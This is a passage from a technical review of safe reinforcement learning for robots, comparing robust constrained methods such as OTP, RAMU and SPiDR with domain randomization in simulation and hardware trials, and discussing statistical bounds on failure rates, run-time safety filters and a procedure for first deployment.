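Domain randomization roughly halved failures when it varied the property that later changed. OTP used no altered simulators and failed in 13% of cases, 46% fewer than domain randomization's 24%. This is the most direct evidence that worst-case training makes a policy safer than averaging does.

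Domain randomization also earned the most reward, 14% more than plain training. Queeney and colleagues attribute its lower safe share to its focus on average performance over the training distribution. No method in the table was best on both safety and reward, so whether OTP's extra safety is worth the lost reward depends on the machine. Among the robust methods with a safe share above 80%, only the adversary at 5% did worse than another method on all three measures. OTP was safer, had a lower cost and earned slightly more reward, although the difference in reward was not significant.

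Queeney and colleagues compared each method with OTP in paired t-tests at the 5% level. OTP had a significantly higher safe share and a significantly lower cost than every method except the 10% adversary. It earned significantly more reward than plain training and the 10% adversary, and significantly less than domain randomization of the right property. Its reward did not differ significantly from that of the remaining methods.

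Every test includes OTP, so none shows whether RAMU, at 80%, is really safer than domain randomization, at 76%. Each method produced 25 policies, five for each task, so a single policy that passes everywhere instead of failing everywhere adds 4 points to the safe share. RAMU's lead over domain randomization corresponds to one such policy, and OTP's lead to just under three. The p-values may also be too small. This would happen if the tests used each pair of policy and environment as an independent sample, because one policy's results on two similar torso lengths are not independent evidence.

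The averages hide large differences between tasks:

- Both versions of the adversary produced very safe policies for the two quadruped tasks, while OTP met the constraint more consistently in the cartpole task and the two walker tasks. The near tie between 87% and 88% therefore combines opposite results.
- OTP was safer than RAMU in four of the five tasks.
- RAMU was at least as safe as both kinds of domain randomization in four of the five tasks.
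- Domain randomization of the right property had trouble with the running walker and the running quadruped, in test environments outside its training range.

Domain randomization trained on the middle half of each test range, so roughly half of the test cases behind its 76% used dynamics covered in training. If it was safe in 90% of those cases, for instance, it was safe in only 62% of the rest. OTP trained at a single value and had no such advantage. Comparing the methods only on the outer half of each range would be fairer to OTP and would probably widen the gap, although OTP's score would also fall because those conditions are harder.

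OTP also outperformed plain training when Queeney and colleagues replaced the CRPO rule with a Lagrange multiplier, raising the safe share from 62% to 92% and removing 79% of the failures. Relative to plain training with CRPO, cost fell from 0.83 to 0.25 and reward rose slightly, from 1.02 to 1.05. During training, OTP policies were within budget 91% of the time, compared with 85%.

They did not repeat this experiment with domain randomization. This matters because changing the enforcement rule raised the safe share of plain training by 11 points, as much as OTP's lead over domain randomization under CRPO. If the multiplier helps domain randomization as much as it helped plain training, its safe share would rise to about 87%, and OTP, at 92%, would keep only about half of its lead.

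### SPiDR when an untrained property changes

In the tests by Queeney and co-authors, domain randomization did far better when it varied the same property that changed in testing. In most of their simulated tests, As and colleagues changed at least one property that the training simulators had kept fixed, which is the harder case. They compared SPiDR with nominal constrained training, constrained domain randomization and RAMU, using five seeds for each.

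Four of the six tasks come from the RWRL suite. In PointGoal2, from the Safety Gym suite, a small robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones and movable vases. In RaceCar, a car drives to a goal around three obstacles, and the cost for hitting one grows with the car's kinetic energy.

| Task | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | motor strength | pole length |
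| Walker walk | motor strength | torso length |
| Quadruped run | strength of the lifting and extending motors | torso density, friction, strength of the turning motors |
| Humanoid walk | hip-motor strength | friction, knee-motor strength |
| PointGoal2 | motor strength | joint damping, mass |
| RaceCar | parameters of a simplified car model | tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, which neither nominal training nor domain randomization did. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four RWRL tasks but much worse on RaceCar, where only SPiDR stayed within budget. As and colleagues plot the costs against the budget instead of tabulating them, so the reduction cannot be given as a percentage like OTP's 73%.

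SPiDR and domain randomization use the same randomized simulators and the same rules for enforcing the constraint, but only SPiDR adds the penalty for disagreement. SPiDR's improvement over domain randomization must therefore come from the penalty or from the freedom to choose its weight, κ.

Disagreement about motor strength protects a policy against a longer pole, probably because both changes matter most in the same states, such as those with the pole near upright. A policy that avoids these states, or moves gently in them, would then be safer under both changes.

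SPiDR's safety margin was small in the humanoid task. The average penalty barely matched the increase in cost between training and test, so a somewhat greater change in friction or knee strength might have pushed the policy over its budget.

The results also depend on how the team chose κ, a parameter that domain randomization doesn't have. If the test environments influenced that choice, the results would be too favourable. A separate pole-balancing experiment suggests that the choice need not be very precise. In it, As and colleagues varied motor strength over several ranges and tried nine values of κ from 0 to 0.95. A value of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range but gave up some reward.

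They also repeated the balancing task with PPO and a different way of enforcing the constraint, which keeps a running total of cost and penalizes reward once the total exceeds the budget. With κ at zero, the policy still violated the constraint in the altered simulator. At κ = 1, the highest value tested, it met the constraint and lost little reward. The κ penalty therefore helps with more than one learning algorithm, at least on this simple task.

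The comparison with RAMU is less even because RAMU trained only in the nominal simulator, as its inventors intended, while SPiDR trained on a range of motor strengths. As and colleagues point out that RAMU is compatible with domain randomization and that combining them could improve RAMU's transfer. Their test compares the two methods as published, but does not show whether penalizing disagreement works better than weighting the worst targets when both methods have the same simulators.

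### RobustRLlib and the drawer task

*RobustRLlib*, a benchmark published by Chen, Hu and colleagues in October 2026, tests SPiDR again on different machines. Its software library combines 17 robust algorithms, including RAMU and SPiDR, with six standard ones. It tests these two safe methods only on advanced robots in the Isaac Lab simulator, comparing them with ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomization, and ATLA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts the policy's observations.

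In one task, a simulated Franka robot arm opens a drawer. Chen and colleagues tested the policies under 14 conditions outside the ranges used in training. An episode counts as a success if the drawer opens more than 30 cm, and as safe if the total cost for approaching or exceeding joint limits stays within the episode's budget.

| PPO with | Successful episodes | Episodes within the cost budget |
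|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | about 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR | 99.6% | 84% |

The difference of 84 percentage points is by far the largest in any of these experiments, but it probably does not measure the benefit of SPiDR over constrained domain randomization, because the randomized policy seems to have had no cost constraint at all. Chen and colleagues describe domain randomization only as sampling physical parameters, list the constrained methods as a separate family, and say they measured joint-limit cost for every method to compare "unconstrained and constrained learners". The score of 0% also suggests this, since a policy that had learned to respect the budget on average would normally keep at least some episodes within it.

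If so, the drawer result combines the effects of two changes, adding a constraint and adding the disagreement penalty. Running SPiDR with κ = 0, which is constrained domain randomization, would separate them. The result more clearly shows that a policy can do a task almost perfectly under altered dynamics and still break its safety limit in every episode, so robustness in reward is little evidence of safety.

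The 84% also measures something different from the safe shares above, because it counts individual episodes, whereas Queeney and co-authors average the cost over ten episodes before comparing it with the budget. A policy with 84% of its episodes within budget could pass or fail that test, depending on how far the other 16% exceed the budget.

In the other robot task, a Unitree G1 humanoid has to keep walking while its motor commands arrive 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest return on this robot survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands. According to Chen and colleagues, only the robust safe methods, and SPiDR in particular, scored well on both performance and safety in the two tasks.

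"Safety" on the humanoid means staying up for the full 20 seconds, so the result does not show that SPiDR meets a cost budget when commands are delayed. The result is still useful because delay is a different kind of change from a heavier torso or a slippery floor.

### Stronger and combined changes

The rest of the benchmark measures only reward, but it gives some idea of the effect of more severe changes than those in the constrained tests. Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust algorithms with six standard ones under 220 altered conditions, grouped into four levels of difficulty. For the simulated runners, for example, the levels change gravity by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. On a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher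 at the most severe.

Among the algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomization with SAC did best when the dynamics changed. Queeney and co-authors likewise found that domain randomization earned the most reward, but in their experiments it was weak on safety, which this part of the benchmark did not measure.

The team also tested several changes at once on a hopping robot and an arm that pushes an object. They used one of the strongest algorithms that interact with a simulator and one of the strongest that learn from a fixed dataset. Changes to the dynamics did the most damage of any single type, and the combination did more damage than any of its parts. Both algorithms fell below half of their normal scores.

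Most of the constrained experiments, by contrast, change one property at a time. A machine that is heavier, more worn and slower to respond than its simulator could therefore produce more violations than OTP's 13% or R3C's overshoot of 0.10 suggest. The reward results make this likely but don't prove it, because a robot that falls over early earns little reward but may also stop exceeding its joint speed limits.

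### How fair were the baselines?

Each experiment gives at least one method an advantage.

| Experiment | Did the baselines have a cost constraint? | Simulators available in training | Connection to the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3C on six tasks | yes, but there was no domain randomization | three for the robust methods, effectively one for plain training | run by the inventors of R3C |
| OTP, RAMU, adversary and randomization on five tasks | yes | a range for domain randomization, one for the others | run by inventors of OTP and RAMU |
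| SPiDR on six tasks | yes | a range for SPiDR and domain randomization, one for nominal training and RAMU | run by the inventors of SPiDR |
| SPiDR and others on the drawer | probably not | a range for SPiDR and domain randomization | one author in common with SPiDR |

OTP was safer than domain randomization despite having less information from simulators, which strengthens the case for OTP. The case for R3C is weaker because plain constrained training, its baseline, could not use the altered simulators at all. Simulator access gave neither SPiDR nor domain randomization an advantage over the other.

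Authorship is a concern in every row because inventors know how to tune their own method and have less reason to spend weeks improving a rival. Laixi Shi is an author of both SPiDR and *RobustRLlib*, so the benchmark is not a fully independent confirmation of SPiDR, although most of its authors did not work on the method. The most independent evidence is about RAMU, which As and colleagues tested as a competitor. They confirmed that it performs well on the RWRL tasks but found that it doesn't on RaceCar. No outside group tested OTP or R3C in these experiments.

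All the main comparisons use five seeds per task. That is enough to detect a large effect, such as the rise from 51% to 87%, but differences of a few points between robust methods could easily change with new seeds.

A more basic problem is that the baselines used the full budget in training. Domain randomization earned 14% more reward than plain training and had relatively many violations. A designer could give up some of that reward by training it with a budget of, say, 70 violations instead of 100, which would make the robot slower. Its safe share would probably rise above 76%, and it might reach 87% with as much reward as OTP. The same objection applies to plain constrained training. OTP's policies had the fewest violations in the nominal simulator, so part of their success may come simply from a larger margin below the budget.

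To rule this out, experimenters would have to train each baseline with several budgets and compare the methods at equal reward. As and colleagues tried smaller budgets, but only on a real car. OTP and SPiDR can in principle do better than a smaller budget by requiring more caution in risky states, but the simulated comparisons do not show how much this helps.

### The missing comparison between R3C and constrained randomization

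None of these experiments compares R3C with constrained domain randomization. Both methods need a simulator with adjustable physics and their requirements are otherwise nearly the same, so a team with such a simulator must choose between them without direct evidence. The closest test is the earlier experiment in which robust MPO beat domain randomization, but it measured only reward.

R3C changes the critics' targets, while domain randomization changes the simulators the episodes run in. A test with four methods would separate these effects.

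| Episodes run in | Ordinary targets | Worst-case targets |
|---|---|---|
| The nominal simulator | plain constrained training | R3C |
| Randomized simulators | constrained domain randomization | R3C's targets with randomized episodes |

If the methods in the right-hand column are safer at equal reward, the worst-case targets are responsible. If those in the bottom row are safer, running full episodes on altered machines matters more, perhaps because only those episodes contain gradual failures. The bottom-right method might be the safest of the four, since its critics would be trained on those failures and would not average them out.

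A fair test would give all four methods the same values of the altered property and equal computation. If R3C trains with torso lengths of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, domain randomization should use those three lengths rather than a wider range. R3C with three simulators takes three physics steps per action, so domain randomization should get three times as many actions, or at least the same total running time, including time spent training the critics. The test could also include SPiDR on the same terms, counting its comparison simulators in the total.

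Experimenters should give every method the same rule for enforcing the constraint and the same number of tuning runs on separate validation dynamics, then test them all on held-out dynamics and report both overshoot and safe share. Mankowitz and colleagues report only overshoot, while Queeney and co-authors report safe share and relative cost, so readers can't directly compare R3C's improvement of 45–47% with OTP's 73%.

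Such a test would need more seeds than any of the existing ones. Suppose that safe shares vary between policies with a standard deviation of 30 points. The experimenters would then need about 117 policies per method, or 23 to 24 seeds for each of five tasks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points, the size of OTP's lead over domain randomization. Queeney and colleagues report that five seeds of one task take about a day on one graphics card. At that speed, each method would take roughly 23 days on a single card, and R3C would take longer because of its additional simulators.

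## Moving a trained policy to real hardware

In the simulated tests, the experimenters knew what had changed because they had changed it themselves, but they have no list of the ways a real robot differs from the simulator. Its feet slip and bounce in ways that a simulator's contact model only approximates, its commands reach the motors late, its sensors are slightly wrong, and its joints loosen with use. These effects occur together, and nobody knows what range to sample them from. Because of wear, the same robot may even behave differently in the tenth trial than in the first.

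Small errors can break a constraint. If a car travels at 2 metres per second and its commands arrive 50 milliseconds late, it moves 10 centimetres before each command takes effect. A policy that learned in simulation to pass an obstacle with 5 centimetres to spare may then hit it.

Hardware also restricts the choice of constraint, because the cost has to be measured. On their quadruped, As and colleagues limited joint angles because the robot measures these reliably, without filtering or estimation. Contact forces might matter more for damage, but many robots can only estimate them.

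### SPiDR on a race car and a quadruped

None of the R3C or OTP experiments described above used a physical robot. However, As and colleagues tested SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement between randomized simulators, on two physical machines.

| | Remote-controlled race car | Unitree Go1 quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Task | drive to a goal past three obstacles | follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning |
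| Cost per step | the car's kinetic energy if it is touching an obstacle, plus 1 if it is outside the arena | 1 if any joint is beyond 75% of its limit |
| Trials per policy | 5 | 10 |
| Held constant | starting position, roughly | sequence of commands |

The quadruped's constraint is stricter than its mechanical limits because its legs can collide with each other before any joint reaches the end of its range. Such a collision can damage the robot or make it fall.

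As and colleagues trained every policy entirely in simulation, using five random seeds, and compared SPiDR with constrained domain randomization. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. They show the costs only in plots, so the size of the difference is hard to state exactly.

SPiDR's more cautious policies did not perform worse at the tasks. On the car, they earned more reward than the domain randomization policies, which drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the quadruped, both methods' policies lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware.

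As and colleagues repeated the quadruped experiment with PPO instead of SAC and enforced the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. Domain randomization again met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the robot. The result therefore does not depend on one learning algorithm, although the repeat used the same robot and constraint.

### Tuning on the real robot

SPiDR's pessimism weight κ came partly from tests on the robots themselves. As and colleagues recommend three steps:

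1. Measure the typical disagreement v in simulation.
2. Choose a range of κ that makes the penalty κv about as large as the cost of a violation.
3. Run the policy with the largest κ on the real system, then lower κ until the measured cost is close to the budget.

If the largest κ is high enough, the first deployment is safe and the later ones only recover reward, but the designer can't check beforehand whether it is high enough. The team tried κ values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the car, and found that at 45 the car met the constraint and still reached the goal.

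This tuning gives SPiDR an advantage in the comparison, because ordinary domain randomization has no κ to adjust. The fairest equivalent would be to train ordinary domain randomization with a smaller cost budget and adjust that budget on the robot. As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0 on the car. Both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation.

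This is the best available evidence that a safety margin would not work as well as SPiDR's penalty. But it covers only two budgets on one machine, and the training algorithm may have caused the failure at a budget of 0. A budget between 0 and 7.5 might have worked.

### Why the comparison with RAMU is weak

As and colleagues also ran RAMU on the quadruped. The robot followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial without falling. The two methods had performed about equally well in the simulated RWRL tasks.

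The gap is large, but it is little evidence of how well RAMU's way of weighting the worst targets works. Only SPiDR had randomized simulators, as in the simulated comparison, and As and colleagues think this is the main reason RAMU failed. RAMU also ran with its default settings, while SPiDR had its κ tuned on the robot.

The 12% also measures whether the robot followed its commands, not whether it kept its joint violations within budget. The team reports no hardware trials of plain constrained training, so the result does not show whether RAMU was better or worse than training without a robustness method.

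### How little a few trials establish

Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
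| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten clean trials are therefore compatible with a robot that falls about once in every four attempts. Each race-car policy had five clean trials, which hardly rule out a failure rate of almost half.

The bound also applies to how often episodes fail, whereas the constraint limits their average cost. Suppose a robot has a budget of 100 violations per 1,000-step episode and commits 50 in each of ten trials. If it actually fails in 26% of episodes, with a violation on every step, and commits 50 violations in the rest, its expected cost is 0.74 × 50 + 0.26 × 1,000 = 297, almost three times the budget. Conversely, a policy that commits 110 violations in 60% of episodes and 20 in the others exceeds 100 most of the time but has an expected cost of only 74.

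Bounding the expected cost requires some limit on how high the cost of an episode can go. With costs between 0 and 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives

expected cost ≤ measured average + 1,000 × √(ln 20 / 2n)

with 95% confidence. For ten trials with an average of 50, the upper bound is 437. Bringing it down to 100 would take 600 trials. The inequality allows for the most variable costs possible, so methods that use the observed variation can often do better. But they can't rule out a rare, very costly episode that has not yet occurred. This matters for the race car, where one fast collision costs far more than several gentle ones.

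Repeated trials of one policy also provide little information about the training method. If one training run in five produces an unsafe policy, a team that trains once has an 80% chance of getting a safe one, and more trials of that policy will not reveal that other runs can fail. Testing policies from five seeds is better, but five safe policies still leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy. Pooling 50 trials from five policies as if they were independent would give a misleadingly low bound of 6%.

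Trials of the same policy are also not fully independent if they share a floor, a battery and a starting position. As and colleagues repeated the same commands for each policy, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but means the trials cover fewer of the situations the robot would meet in use.

### Theory and training methods for transfer

Much of the research on safe transfer has not been tested on hardware. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs for Sim2Real Transfer Learning* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2022) adds a stability requirement to the earlier robust constrained framework. Despite its title, the paper contains no experiments in simulation or on a robot.

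Russel and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else. For a pole on a cart, V might measure how far the pole is from standing still and upright. If V never rises as the system moves, the system stays near the resting state. They turn the decrease in V into a constraint signal and require its total to be at least zero under the worst transition model. They also propose adding the decrease to the reward to speed up learning when the constraint concerns something else, such as avoiding obstacles.

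However, constraining the total decrease in V is weaker than requiring V to decrease at every step. Without discounting, the total is the starting value of V minus its final value. If V goes from 4 to 9 and then to 1, the total decrease is 3, so the episode passes even though the pole swung away from upright. The claimed stability guarantee therefore seems to need a separate constraint at each step. The designer also has to find a suitable V, which the paper calls difficult and dependent on the machine.

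In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) consider a robot that continues to learn after the move. They first train a "guide" policy to explore safely in a controlled environment, without any task reward. During this training they disturb its actions with random noise or an adversary, or reward it for acting more randomly. In the new environment, a "student" policy learns the actual task. The student acts until the first cost in an episode, then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode.

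Zubia and colleagues report that guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs, and some transferred without any violations, but they list no robot trials among their contributions. They also prove that a guide will be safe in the new environment if it is safe under every model within a distance δ of the training dynamics and δ is large enough to include the new dynamics. Those dynamics are unknown during training, so the designer cannot use the theorem to choose how strong the disturbances should be. On a physical robot, the guide may also act too late, because it takes over only after a cost has occurred, and the first cost could be a broken leg.

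### Statistical verification before deployment

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, from August 2026, includes hardware. The method alternates between training a policy and testing it on randomly drawn simulated scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The policy fails a scenario if it breaks any limit at any step or earns less than a promised minimum reward. The algorithm adds the failed scenarios to the training set, improves the policy and restarts the test from zero.

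A policy passes if it completes the test without failing. The team set the test so that, with 99% confidence, a passing policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. By the same reasoning as for robot trials, this takes about 459 scenarios without a failure, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a robot. After each pass, the algorithm enlarges the region of starting states and tries again.

For a cartpole, the final region was 6.14 times as large as the one from a mathematically certified linear controller, and for a quadrotor it was 224 times as large. If these are ratios of volume, the gap between them comes from the number of state dimensions, which is four for the cartpole and twelve for the quadrotor, and both correspond to a region about 57% longer in each direction.

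The certificate covers only the simulator and the disturbances used in the test. In the more robust version, the disturbances were 5% noise on the observations and 1% noise on the actions, with no changes to mass or length. Policies that had passed the test only in its first, smallest region failed to complete a quadrotor course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator than the one used for the test.

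The team ran its final policies on a physical cartpole and a physical quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing on them. The policy trained with noise brought the cart to rest in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 14 to 20 seconds for the policy trained without noise. On the quadrotor, the linear controller failed when the fan was on, while both learned policies completed the course.

These trials measured settling time and tracking error, not the rate of constraint violations, and included no policies trained with domain randomization. Four reinforcement learning methods that used it had failed the simulated test. One of them, a Lagrangian method, broke a limit in 2.6% of cartpole scenarios and 48% of quadrotor scenarios, though the test was harsh for this method because it limits average cost and does not try to avoid every violation. The team ran only certified or verified controllers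 on hardware, which was a sensible precaution but leaves open how the rejected policies would have done.

### Run-time safety filters

A policy's training need not be the only protection. A run-time safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it looks dangerous. One common type uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. The filter then enforces

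rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant, and changes the policy's action as little as possible. With α = 2 per second, a robot half a metre from the obstacle may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one 10 centimetres away at up to 0.2. If the policy asks for 0.6 at 10 centimetres, the filter reduces it to 0.2.

This rule applies at every step, whereas a budget limits only an average, so the rule can prevent isolated dangerous actions that a budget allows. But it needs accurate measurements and a model of how actions change h. If a sensor places the obstacle 10 centimetres too far away, the filter in the example allows twice the proper speed. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) warn that noisy estimates of a humanoid's state make run-time filters hard to use.

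They therefore applied the filter during training and rewarded actions that needed no correction. The table shows how often the resulting policies reached a goal without a collision in 1,000 simulated navigation tasks.

| Training | With a run-time filter | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained without one. The policy trained with both needed the filter much less. Yang and colleagues also ran policies trained with both on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no run-time filter. Their hardware evidence supports filtering during training more than filtering at run time.

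In simulation, a filter prevented most of the remaining failures even for the best policy, which suggests that it is still a useful complement. The filter that Kwon and colleagues added to insulin policies also helped.

### A procedure for a first deployment

A team with a trained policy could combine these methods as follows.

1. Test the frozen policy on the held-out dynamics set aside for the final test, including at least one effect that the training simulators lacked.
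2. Run the policies that pass in a higher-fidelity simulator with better models of contact and motors. This step is better for rejecting policies than for ranking them. In the quadrotor study, Gazebo exposed the weak early policies, but the three final controllers performed about equally well there and differently on the real machine.
3. Add a run-time filter for the violations that could cause damage, and repeat the simulated tests with it, including realistic sensor errors. In the robot trials, record every intervention. A trial that was safe only because the filter stepped in is evidence for the filter and should not count as a success for the policy alone.
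4. Write down a stopping rule before the first trial. For example, the team might stop testing after any fall or hard collision, and end an episode early once its cost reaches the budget. An episode that ends early should count as a failure. When calculating the average cost, the team should assign it the highest cost it could have reached, because otherwise stopping early would make the policy look safer.
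5. Start with the most cautious policy, low speeds and soft obstacles, and fix the number of trials in advance. To claim a failure rate below 5%, the team needs 59 independent trials without a failure. If it changes the policy, κ or the filter, it should start the count again from zero. It should also repeat some trials after the robot has been in use for a while, since wear may have changed the dynamics.
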